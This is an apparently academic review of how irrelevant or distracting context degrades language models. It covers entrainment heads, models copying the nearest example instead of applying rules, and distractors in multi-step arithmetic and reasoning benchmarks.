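The study compares models of different sizes and concludes that smaller ones depend more on repeating the tokens themselves, while larger ones pick up the topic or style of the context and favour similar sentences. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) explain the effect of size by two opposing tendencies. Pattern matching reproduces any token in the context, while semantic filtering suppresses content that conflicts with what the model learned in training. They argue that both grow stronger in larger models, but that filtering works only on content with a meaning to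 check, such as a false claim about Germany's capital, and not on a stray word such as "Calculator".

A variable name from an unrelated function is probably more like the stray word, since no stored fact conflicts with naming a counter `result`. But Kukreja and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so the two tendencies are an interpretation, and no one has located them inside a model.

### Switching off the heads responsible

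Niu and colleagues did look inside a model, searching Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads that produce entrainment. Testing heads one at a time would miss groups that act together, and 1,024 heads have far too many combinations to try. They therefore used differentiable masking, which works as follows:

1. Multiply the output of each head by a switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off.
2. Give each switch an adjustable score that sets how likely it is to be on. Random noise and a smooth approximation make it possible to adjust the scores gradually, even though the switches themselves have only two positions.
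3. Adjust the scores to lower the distracting token's logit relative to the correct token's, with a penalty that keeps the set of selected heads small.
4. Switch off the selected heads and test the model on facts that the search did not use.

For the relation between countries and capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Across the 15 relations, the share ranged from 2.9% to 10.7%.

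Switching off the 36 heads almost eliminated entrainment for capitals. In the intact model, the context raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24 and its average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the heads off, the logit rose by only 0.14 and the token ranked about 1,290th. The correct answer ranked first throughout.

The side effects were small. Accuracy in correcting spelling and translating words from a few examples fell by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although accuracy in virology fell by almost five points.

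Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation because each relation yielded a different set of heads. Their own checks make this less certain. When they repeated the search five times for capitals, it selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32–55% of the heads that either had found. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but it is low enough that two relations could yield different sets even if the mechanism were the same. Switching off the heads for capitals also reduced entrainment in other relations, and for a country's largest city it reduced entrainment almost as much as switching off that relation's own heads.

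*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) tested whether the same attention heads matter across 19 types of relation. Zheng and Shi selected 80 heads using a mixture of all the types, and 75 of them also appeared in at least one of the sets selected for a single type. Heads that rarely reappeared from one search to another had almost no effect. On average, switching off the 80 shared heads moved the balance between the correct and distracting tokens back by 1.46 times the amount that the distractor had shifted it, overshooting the model's original behaviour. This effect was slightly larger than the average for the sets tailored to one type, and performance on ordinary questions suffered less. The evidence now favours a shared core, with some heads that matter more for particular relations.

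Removing entrainment does not remove all the harm from a distracting context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* compares the heads shared by at least half of its 16 relations (2–4% of all heads) with sets of heads chosen separately for each relation. It averages the results over the same six models as before.

| Heads switched off | Sentence-level entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with a true but distracting statement |
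|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Switching off the heads for each relation almost eliminated entrainment, but accuracy with the distracting statement rose by only 1.4 points, partly because this also damaged the models' general ability to answer. Even allowing for that damage, the statement still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, about half of the original loss. Either the context also causes errors in some other way, or the entrainment score doesn't capture everything that happens when a model generates text freely. None of these experiments used code, so it is unknown whether the same heads cause variable names to leak.

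### Why training produces the effect

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces the preference for repeated tokens to a pattern in ordinary text. In English Wikipedia (5.7 billion tokens), the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to appear again. An article that has mentioned Vienna three times will probably mention it again, so a model can improve its predictions by making earlier words more likely.

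To test whether repetition helps with prediction, researchers trained small models of 267 million parameters to predict the last quarter of each stretch of text from the first three quarters. Hiding the words that would recur made the predictions worse than hiding the same number of words at random. Recurring words are therefore useful to a model in training, but repetition may not be the only reason, because these words also tend to reveal the topic.

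Large models show a strong form of the effect when text repeats many times. After several repetitions of "Answer is A", LLaMA-7B raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Yan and colleagues then kept two tokens fixed and randomized the rest in each repetition. The probability of the repeated token rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions when the two tokens were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when they were apart. Preventing each token from attending to the one before it made the effect for adjacent tokens about ten times weaker. Induction depends on the same link between neighbouring tokens, so it probably explains much of this result. The Wikipedia counts fit entrainment more closely, since they depend only on whether a word has appeared before, not on the words that preceded it.

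The same preference for words in the context can improve or worsen a model's answers. In multiple-choice questions, examples that repeat "Answer:" followed by a letter lead the model to reply with a letter. Replacing the text of the example questions and options with random tokens did not weaken this benefit. But compared with ordinary examples, five examples whose correct answer was always D raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 60% to 77% on questions whose answer was D and lowered it from 64% to 58% on the other questions.

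Source code probably strengthens the preference, because programmers define a variable and then use it repeatedly. In most training files, a name from a few lines earlier is a good guess for the next name. When a prompt puts an unrelated example before a task, the example's names are no longer good guesses, but they still become more likely in the output.

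## Copying the nearest example instead of applying the instructions

A variable name can leak because one token has become more likely. When a comparison leaks, as in the counting example, the model has also failed to follow the part of the prompt that asked for something else. Yang and colleagues test for this second failure with tasks designed to distinguish copying from rule-following.

### The made-up-word task

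Each prompt describes a small invented language in which words such as "big" and "many" add endings to a noun. The table shows one prompt, with the lines grouped by purpose.

| Line in the prompt | What it provides |
|---|---|
| big trum = trum-or | "big" adds *-or* |
| small dap = dap-il | "small" adds *-il* |
| many pab = pab-nak | "many" adds *-nak* |
| one fen = fen-um | "one" adds *-um* |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | a combination |
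| small one gib = gib-il-um | a combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | the combination closest to the question |
| big many wug = ? | the question |

Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*. The closest example also has "big" but has "one" where the question has "many", so a model that reuses the example's endings writes *wug-or-um*. Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't rely on a fixed rule from its training data. However, each definition is itself a tiny example from which the model has to infer the rule, rather than an instruction in an ordinary sentence.

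Yang and colleagues measured the preference between the two answers as

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

where p_c is the probability of the copied form and p_r that of the form that follows the rules. If a model gives *wug-or-um* a probability of 3% and *wug-or-nak* 1%, P(copy) is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. The other 96% doesn't enter into the calculation, so a high P(copy) does not mean that the model usually writes the copied form. Pythia-1.4B, an openly released research model, has a P(copy) of 0.75 but wrote the copied form in only 19% of its answers. In 42% it used another combination from the prompt, in 38% it stopped after one ending, and in 1% it was right.

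### Results for 17 models

Of the 17 models, six (all five Pythia models and the smallest Qwen2.5) had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, three had between 0.49 and 0.58, and eight had 0.30 or less. The table gives some of the results. "Ranks first" means the model gave the correct form a higher probability than any of the other three combinations of endings, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

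| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Writes the correct form | Writes the copied form | Stops after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 75% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 52% |
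| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

Pythia-12B copies the nearest example and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly doesn't, so size doesn't explain which of these models copy. Choosing the correct form is also much easier than writing it. OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct form first on 69% of the prompts but wrote it on only 30%, usually because it stopped too early.

### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

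To find out what the models were relying on, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the position where the answer begins to selected words in the prompt. The words stay in the prompt, but the model can't read them directly at the moment it answers. The researchers then recorded the change in

m = log p_r − log p_c

which is positive when the model prefers the correct form.

Pythia-2.8B started at m = −2.1, so the copied form was about eight times as likely as the correct one. Blocking the conflicting ending in the closest example (*-um* in the table) raised m to +2.6, making the correct form more likely than the copied one. In the Pythia models, this ending had about twice as much influence as the requested value (the word "many" in the question).

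In Qwen3-8B, blocking the closest ending had little effect, but blocking the requested value lowered m from +8.9 to −1.5, so the model then leaned towards the copied form. Even a model that almost never copies therefore seems to have a tendency to copy the example, which the question normally overrides. Blocking unrelated lines changed m by less than 0.3 in every model tested, so the effects don't come from disturbing the prompt in general.

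Deleting the closest example had a similar effect. It made Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-0.6B prefer the correct form, with m rising by 3.2 to 3.5, but Qwen3-8B did not benefit. This is some support for leaving misleading examples out of the prompt, at least for models that tend to copy. However, a model that prefers the correct form over the copied one won't necessarily write it.

Even when copying, the Pythia models could use the question to choose among forms already in the prompt, but they could rarely build a new one. Yang and colleagues ran a second prompt that asked for the other value, took the model's internal representation of that value, and inserted it at an early layer while the model processed the first prompt. When the first prompt already contained the combination that the new value required, three Pythia models wrote it 59–69% of the time. When it didn't, they wrote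 it at most 8% of the time, compared with 26% for OLMo-2-7B and 91% for Qwen3-8B.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests something similar. In its task, models infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which is corrupted. The paper hypothesizes that a model represents both the true rule and the false one but can fail to settle on the true one at the end. In both cases, a model can have the relevant information and still give a wrong answer.

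### The order in which the abilities develop

The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo-2-7B and released its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. Yang and colleagues ran their test on these checkpoints to estimate when each ability appeared.

| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Starts the answer with the requested word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right first ending on its own | 76 billion |
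| Writes combinations that the prompt contains | 224 billion |
| Gives the right second ending on its own | 338 billion |
| The requested value influences the answer more than the closest ending does | between 336 and 630 billion |
| Ranks the correct missing form first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the correct missing form on at least 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

At 630 billion tokens, the question had more influence than the example, but the model still chose the correct form less often than chance, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. With a second set of prompts, the model reached the accuracy milestone at 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion, while the shift in influence came at the same point. Even at the last milestone, the model failed to write the correct form on most prompts.

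Plain copying appears much earlier. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 162-million-parameter model and tested whether it could complete random sequences that had already occurred in its context. Accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens, then jumped at about 15 billion, long after the model's general prediction error had levelled off. The timing depended more on the number of weight updates than on the number of tokens, so the figures for the two models aren't strictly comparable, but they differ by a factor of about 100.

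The Pythia models may copy because they were trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B had seen when its shift began. But more training does not always produce the shift, since OLMoE-1B-7B, from the same institute as OLMo-2-7B, never made it in 5 trillion tokens.

Seven of 17 training runs ended with accuracy above chance. In all seven, the question had the greater influence by the time accuracy passed chance, while none of the other ten runs showed a lasting shift toward the question. The shift did not always clearly come before the gain in accuracy. In an older OLMo run, the balance of influence hovered around zero until well after accuracy had begun to rise. When the prompts used arbitrary codes instead of word endings, the two changes in OLMo-2-7B came too close together to separate. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, both happened within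 about 20 steps.

### Suppressing the heads that copy

Yang and colleagues switched off copying heads in several ways to test whether these heads alone kept a model from the right answer. Silencing the five attention heads that pushed hardest towards the copied form raised m by 0.7 to 2.0 in several models, but the copying models still preferred to copy. No set of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking the ending itself, so the behaviour appears to be spread over many heads.

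In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers also disrupted the 16 strongest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. When they supplied the beginning of the answer, the model chose the correct next ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. When the model had to write the whole form, the disruption helped little with the missing combination, raising accuracy from 5% to 11%. It also damaged copying, and accuracy on combinations in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%.

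Yang and colleagues tested a stronger version during training. They trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on about a billion more tokens and penalized it whenever ten copying heads attended to the closest ending. Those heads' attention to that ending fell from about a third to less than 1%, but P(copy) stayed at 0.56–0.57. The closest ending still had more influence than the question, and the model never wrote the correct form.

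### Training that builds the missing answer

Training the model on the task worked where suppression had failed. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, replacing 3% of the text with synthetic documents that defined endings, asked for combinations and gave the answers. These documents used different words, endings and templates from the test. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero, and the model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. After a billion tokens, it was correct on 99.4%, compared with 1.3% for the same model trained on ordinary text. The synthetic documents hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

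Reading definitions was not enough, since replacing the same share of text with real passages that define a term and later use it also left the model at 1.3%. Practice with missing combinations in particular was not necessary either. In the smaller SmolLM2, documents in which every requested combination already appeared on another word worked almost as well (65% and 77% correct in two runs) as documents that asked for missing combinations (71% and 84%). Both kinds of document gave the model repeated practice at answering a question from definitions that held only within that document.

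The gains were limited to tasks close to the practised format. They carried over to versions of the task with codes and with endings from Southern Quechua, but scores on five other tests of combining rules changed by no more than three points. When Yang and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B similar training using small added weights, its score fell by 17–22 points on SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions. A different set of exercises contained definitions of labels or rules and questions about them. Practice on these improved SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 17.6 points when sorting questions into types with made-up names, but had no effect on the word-ending task.

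This makes it doubtful that a developer could stop copying in general with one set of training exercises. A code model would probably need training on prompts in which a similar function conflicts with the request. The choice of examples in the training prompts can matter too. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models fine-tuned with only examples similar to the target were more inclined to copy blindly than models fine-tuned with random examples or a contrasting mixture. Training that always includes a similar example puts less pressure on a model to learn when not to copy it.

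*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) went further and, from the start of training, removed most of the reward for copying. Its method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training error if an induction head could have predicted it from an earlier pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, a billion-parameter model trained this way repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one that skipped the same number of tokens at random.

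The HAPAX model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as giving a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues then removed every example that happened to have the right answer. The HAPAX model scored 22.1%, while the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, which suggests that the ordinary model had copied some of its correct answers. Copying and rule-following seem to be partly separate abilities, which fits the finding that suppressing heads did not produce correct word endings.

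HAPAX would still be a poor way to train a code model. Code has to repeat variable and function names exactly, and the HAPAX model was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Training with HAPAX also still rewards the model for repeating single tokens, so it might not reduce entrainment.

### An earlier and more hopeful result from pruning neurons

Two years before this work, Ali and colleagues reported that removing a few neurons could reduce copying in models they had not retrained. (A neuron here is one unit in a layer of the network.) They first checked how common the problem was in three small models on three tasks, such as forming plurals, and found that most of the wrong answers were answers from the examples. They then looked for the neurons responsible:

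1. Write 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each. The right answer is never one of the examples' answers.
2. On 300 of these prompts, use the cases in which the model copies. Raise each neuron's weights from zero to their normal value in 20 steps and add up how strongly the neuron affects the gap between the copied and correct answers. This technique is called Integrated Gradients.
3. Set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, trying 1% to 10% of a layer in each block of the model.
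4. Keep the layer and percentage that give the best accuracy on the remaining 100 prompts, and use that setting for every other task.

The table gives the accuracy of OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, at turning lower-case letters into capitals.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model | Selected neurons removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| 2 | 72% | 87% | 72% |
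| 3 | 85% | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | 92% | 97% | 92% |

In the main comparison, which covered 18 tasks and eight small models, most scores improved or stayed the same, though they occasionally fell by a few points. The method also worked on three Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though the gains were smaller. On ICLEval, a set of tests of learning from examples, Llama-7B's accuracy at inferring statistical rules rose from 27% to 35% and Llama-3-8B's from 61% to 64%. Ali and colleagues did not test larger models.

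These results look like the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. OPT-350M reached 92% with four examples and no pruning, so it could already capitalise letters. With one example, it only had to identify the task, and weakening a competing answer could be enough. The missing word ending can't come from a model's existing knowledge, because the rules appear only in the prompt. Suppressing a competing answer can help a model select one it can already produce, but it doesn't enable the model to work out the ending from those rules.

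There is also some doubt about whether the pruned neurons are copying neurons. Pruning improved scores on ICLEval's exact-copying exercises too, with Llama-7B rising from 87% to 91% on unstructured text and from 33% to 38% on structured text. If the neurons were responsible for copying in general, removing them should have lowered these scores. They may instead make it harder for the model to recognise what the examples call for, and copied answers would be one result. The final pruning setting was chosen because it gave the highest accuracy on vowel counting, which would favour neurons that interfere in this way.

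### From word endings to control flow

The word-ending task resembles the leak in the counting example. In both tasks, the closest example shares one feature with the request and differs in another. `largest` and `count_even`, for instance, both go through a list but test different conditions. When the model copies the ending or the comparison from the example, most of its answer is right, but the part that should have changed is wrong. Codex's faulty `common` function contains the same kind of error. The patching experiment shows that a model can make this error without having overlooked the request.

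Writing a program is much harder than the word-ending task. The endings always go in the same order and neither changes what the other means, but moving a `return` statement into a loop can change the result of every line around it. The model also has to keep many decisions consistent over many lines of code, while the copied and correct words differ in a single ending. A model that passes the word-ending test could therefore still copy a loop that doesn't suit the program it was asked to write.

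Small changes in presentation made a large difference. In Southern Quechua, several models did well when each ending was a separate token. But in standard spelling, where a token often combines the end of the noun with the first ending, eight models ranked the correct form first on only 1–10% of prompts. Control flow rarely divides neatly into tokens, since one loop may include a header, a condition and several indented lines.

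Training on code doesn't appear to change the tendency to copy much. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had a P(copy) of 0.42, close to the 0.49 of the general model of the same size, and both 7-billion-parameter versions scored 0.02. But the closest example in these prompts is relevant and correct, and the model needs to give the same kind of answer. The prompts contain nothing like an unrelated function, so the experiment can't show how often one would affect a program's structure.

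A direct test could use the same design with code. The prompt might define two ways of going through a list (forwards or backwards) and two stopping rules (at the first negative number or at the first zero), show functions for three of the four combinations, and ask for the fourth. If the fourth were going backwards and stopping at the first zero, it would require a different program from the closest example. Given the list 4, 0, 7, −2, 5, a correct function would start at 5, pass −2 and stop at 0, while one that copied the other stopping rule would stop at −2.

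## Irrelevant facts and wrong paths in multi-step reasoning

In the word-ending task, the model makes one choice between a copied form and a correct one. A distractor has more chances to do harm in a problem with several steps, because a wrong quantity in the second step carries through to the answer even if the model makes no further mistakes. School arithmetic is useful for studying these errors because researchers can add a fact that leaves the solution unchanged and then look for its effects in the steps the model writes.

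### One irrelevant sentence

An early test of this kind is GSM-IC, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. By varying the sentence's topic, names and numbers, they made 58,052 variants. They used 4,000 of these, mainly to test a version of Codex.

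In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months. The inserted sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The question is how much Maria will spend on soap in a year. Maria needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, so the answer is $48. The table shows how Codex answered with three kinds of prompt, each with one worked example.

| Prompting method | What the model is to write | Its calculation |
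|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reasoning in steps | 8 × 12 = $96 |
| Least-to-most | A list of smaller questions, then their answers | 8 × 10 = 80, then 80 × 12 = $960 |
| Program | Python code that computes the answer | 2 × 12 = 24 bars, or $192 |

The least-to-most answer contains a clear leak. In it, Maria "buys a new bar of soap every 10 months", with both the interval and the words "buys a new" taken from the sentence about the neighbour. The chain-of-thought answer repeats that sentence but doesn't use its number, and is wrong because it doesn't account for a bar lasting two months. The program multiplies where it should divide but contains nothing from the distractor, so the distractor harmed the answer without leaking into it.

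The next table gives Codex's accuracy on the original problems, on the variants, and on the variants with each of three remedies.

| Method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | With an instruction | With a distractor in the example | With a vote over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 93.4% |
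| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 74.6% |

Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved every tested variant of 6 of the 100 problems with chain of thought, 18 with least-to-most and 5 with programs. These low counts overstate how unreliable the model was, because each problem had about 40 variants. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right for only 13% of problems.

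### Why shared names and roles distract

With chain-of-thought prompts, Codex solved 63.1% of the variants when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Names had a smaller effect, with accuracy at 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, such as "Maria's neighbor", and 76.6% when it used a new name. Numbers similar in size to those in the problem lowered accuracy slightly more than very large or small ones. The effect of names almost vanished with least-to-most prompts (77.0% and 78.2%) and for GPT-3.5 with chain of thought (68.7% and 68.1%).

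A likely reason is that a solver has to match each number with its owner, and names are the most obvious way to do that. "Maria's neighbor" contains "Maria", so a loose match assigns the neighbour's 10 months to Maria. A sentence about Ada's shoe size doesn't contain Maria's name, so the same mistake is harder to make. This explanation also fits induction, which promotes whatever followed a name the last time it occurred, but the experiment did not examine the model's internals.

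Results from small models are similar. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added three types of distractor to arithmetic problems in Bengali. The first gave the same kind of quantity for a different person or place, the second gave a different property of the same object, and the third described an event that was cancelled or reversed. The first type was the most harmful, with error rates of 46–94% depending on the model, compared with 24–81% for the second and 27–86% for the third. On one of the two problem sets, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, though these problems contained several distractors each.

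### Three remedies in the prompt

Shi and colleagues first tried giving the model a worked example that contained a distractor. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The solution adds up Elsa's and Anna's apples and never mentions the peaches. They also tried telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". This instruction worked about as well as the example for chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, but less well for program prompting. Neither remedy noticeably lowered accuracy on problems without distractors.

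Self-consistency was the most effective method. The model writes 20 solutions with some randomness, and the most common final answer is chosen. Voting also helps when there is no distractor, so the fair measure is how much accuracy is lost when the irrelevant sentence is added. For chain of thought, voting reduced that loss from 22.6 points to 7.9. With chain of thought or least-to-most, at least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the irrelevant sentence had made wrong paths more likely without removing the right one. Self-consistency requires generating 20 times as much text.

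Adding more examples did not reliably help. Using four worked examples instead of one raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.4% without the instruction and from 76.0% to 70.6% with it.

GSM-IC is now mainly of historical interest. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, on GSM-IC's hardest type of distractor. Their accuracy stayed high however long they reasoned. Later tests therefore use more distractors, or longer and more deceptive ones.

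### Problems built as graphs

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems in a way that lets a program check every step. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, builds each problem in three stages:

1. Draw a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. No chain of arrows leads back to its start, so the quantities can be computed in order. The ones needed for the answer form the solution path.
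2. Add distractors, which are quantities off that path. They may depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on them.
3. Turn every quantity into a sentence and shuffle the sentences.

The table shows a small problem of this kind, in which the task is to find how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 5.

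| Sentence, shortened | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets | 3 | Yes |
| Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that | 4 | Yes |
| Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets | 16, so 1 | Yes |
| Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets | 4 | No |
| Arts Campus has as many Seafood Supermarkets as the three needed quantities together | 8, so 3 | No |

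The last sentence is a well-made distractor, because a model can compute it correctly from true information and still have no use for it.

A parser scores the model's solution on two main measures. Path accuracy requires the solution to use every quantity it needs and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. In one case, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4 (−1 + 5). The solution passes on path accuracy but fails on step accuracy, so the error is in the arithmetic.

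Another published response shows that a correct final answer can hide a reasoning error. At one step, the model subtracted the wrong quantity, one that the problem needed elsewhere. The parser flagged the substitution, but the model still reached the correct answer because both quantities equaled 2. Such coincidences will be common because there are only five possible values.

### More distractors, more errors

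Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. They describe the error rate E as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ was about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones, so doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error by 1.08 and 1.40 respectively. The five-step exponent can't hold over the whole range, because it would raise an error of 57% to more than 200%, whereas the actual error with fifteen distractors was 81%. The results do support the conclusion that each added distractor increases the error more when the problem has more steps.

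### Training on distractors

They then trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, varying how many distractors the problems contained. The table gives step accuracy on new problems.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% |
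| Few | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% |
| Many | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% |

The model trained on clean problems had learned to solve them, but distractors more than halved its score. Training with many distractors removed most of that loss without lowering the score on clean problems. The model trained with only a few distractors did worse than the clean-trained model on both clean problems and long ones.

On problems of up to 15 steps with distractors, wrong paths accounted for about nine-tenths of the clean-trained model's failures. It chose the right path on 41.3% of the problems, and it both chose the right path and got every calculation right on 35.9% of all the problems. Even on the right path, it made calculation errors in 13% of cases, compared with 2% for a model trained on a mixture of distractor levels, so the distractors seem to have disturbed the arithmetic as well.

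On problems longer than any in training, adding a second model that scored partial solutions and kept the most promising raised the best result from 18.6% to 24.2%. But the test distractors came from the same generator as the training ones, and the sentences followed templates, so, as with the word-ending exercises, the gains may not extend far beyond the format used in training.

### Long distractors and reasoning models

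*Lost in the Noise* covers a wider range of tasks and longer distractors, most of them over 12,000 tokens. It uses 11 existing tests of question answering, reasoning, tool use, and alignment, including social bias. Each question appears alone or after random documents, an unrelated chat history, or a hard distractor. For most of the reasoning and alignment tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard distractors, which resemble the question but don't help to answer it. The table gives average scores.

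| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

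The paper's headline figure of an 80% drop comes from the 8B model, whose score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The drop is this big in large part because the score is a harmonic mean, which a single very low result can pull down. On a customer-service test for a retailer, this model went from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores still fell sharply, from 48.5 to 26.8, or by about 45%.

Scores on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, are easier to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 82.7% to about 60% with every kind of distractor. The 8B model fell from 41.0% to about 31% with random documents or chat and to 26.7% with hard distractors. Random documents contain nothing that resembles a step in a competition problem, so borrowed steps probably don't explain the loss those documents caused. Mixing several kinds of distractor did more harm than using one kind of the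 same total length, so length alone doesn't explain the damage either.

### What happens when the model reasons for longer

In *Lost in the Noise*, the models also answered each question five times, and the answers were sorted by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every test examined. This comparison holds the question constant, but it doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model that has taken a wrong path may write more as a result.

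Gema and colleagues came closer to a causal test by varying how much reasoning they asked for. Each prompt mentioned two things, added up to five irrelevant statements containing numbers, and asked how many things there were. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason first, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable when it was asked to reason more. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases hardly affected the models tested, so the harm came mainly from material that looked like part of a calculation.

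In one example, Claude Opus 4 received a prompt that mentioned a board game and a video game, a 13% probability that they were imported, and a friend's remarks that the number of games was probably even and probably no more than 38. Without reasoning, the model answered 2. With a long reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages because such precise numbers seemed relevant. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

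Attention measurements in Qwen3-4B-Thinking fit this account. *Lost in the Noise* reports that, on the same kind of question, the model attends much more to the distractor when it answers wrongly than when it answers correctly, although this is again only a correlation.

### False premises from the distractor

A model can also turn distracting material into a claim about the question. One bias test in *Lost in the Noise* states that two parents, Noor and Miguel, refused to sign a school permission slip, and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, and the model gave that answer without a distractor. When the hard distractor added stories that used the same names, the model's reasoning cited a scene in which Noor listened to Omar and accepted his view, and the model answered "Noor".

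This hallucination is also leakage, since the false premise came from the prompt. In the run without a distractor, the model's reasoning quotes an instruction that each document supports one of the options. If the same instruction came with the stories, the model had some reason to treat them as evidence.

In a second case, a model was asked whether rich or poor people were incompetent. It found a mention of a book accusing Donald Trump of incompetence among the random documents in its prompt and concluded that the answer was poor people, which the mention does not support. Some errors have no visible source in the documents. Given random documents and asked whether a lawyer or a bartender had done well at school, a model chose the lawyer by appealing to a stereotype, and its reasoning used nothing from the documents.

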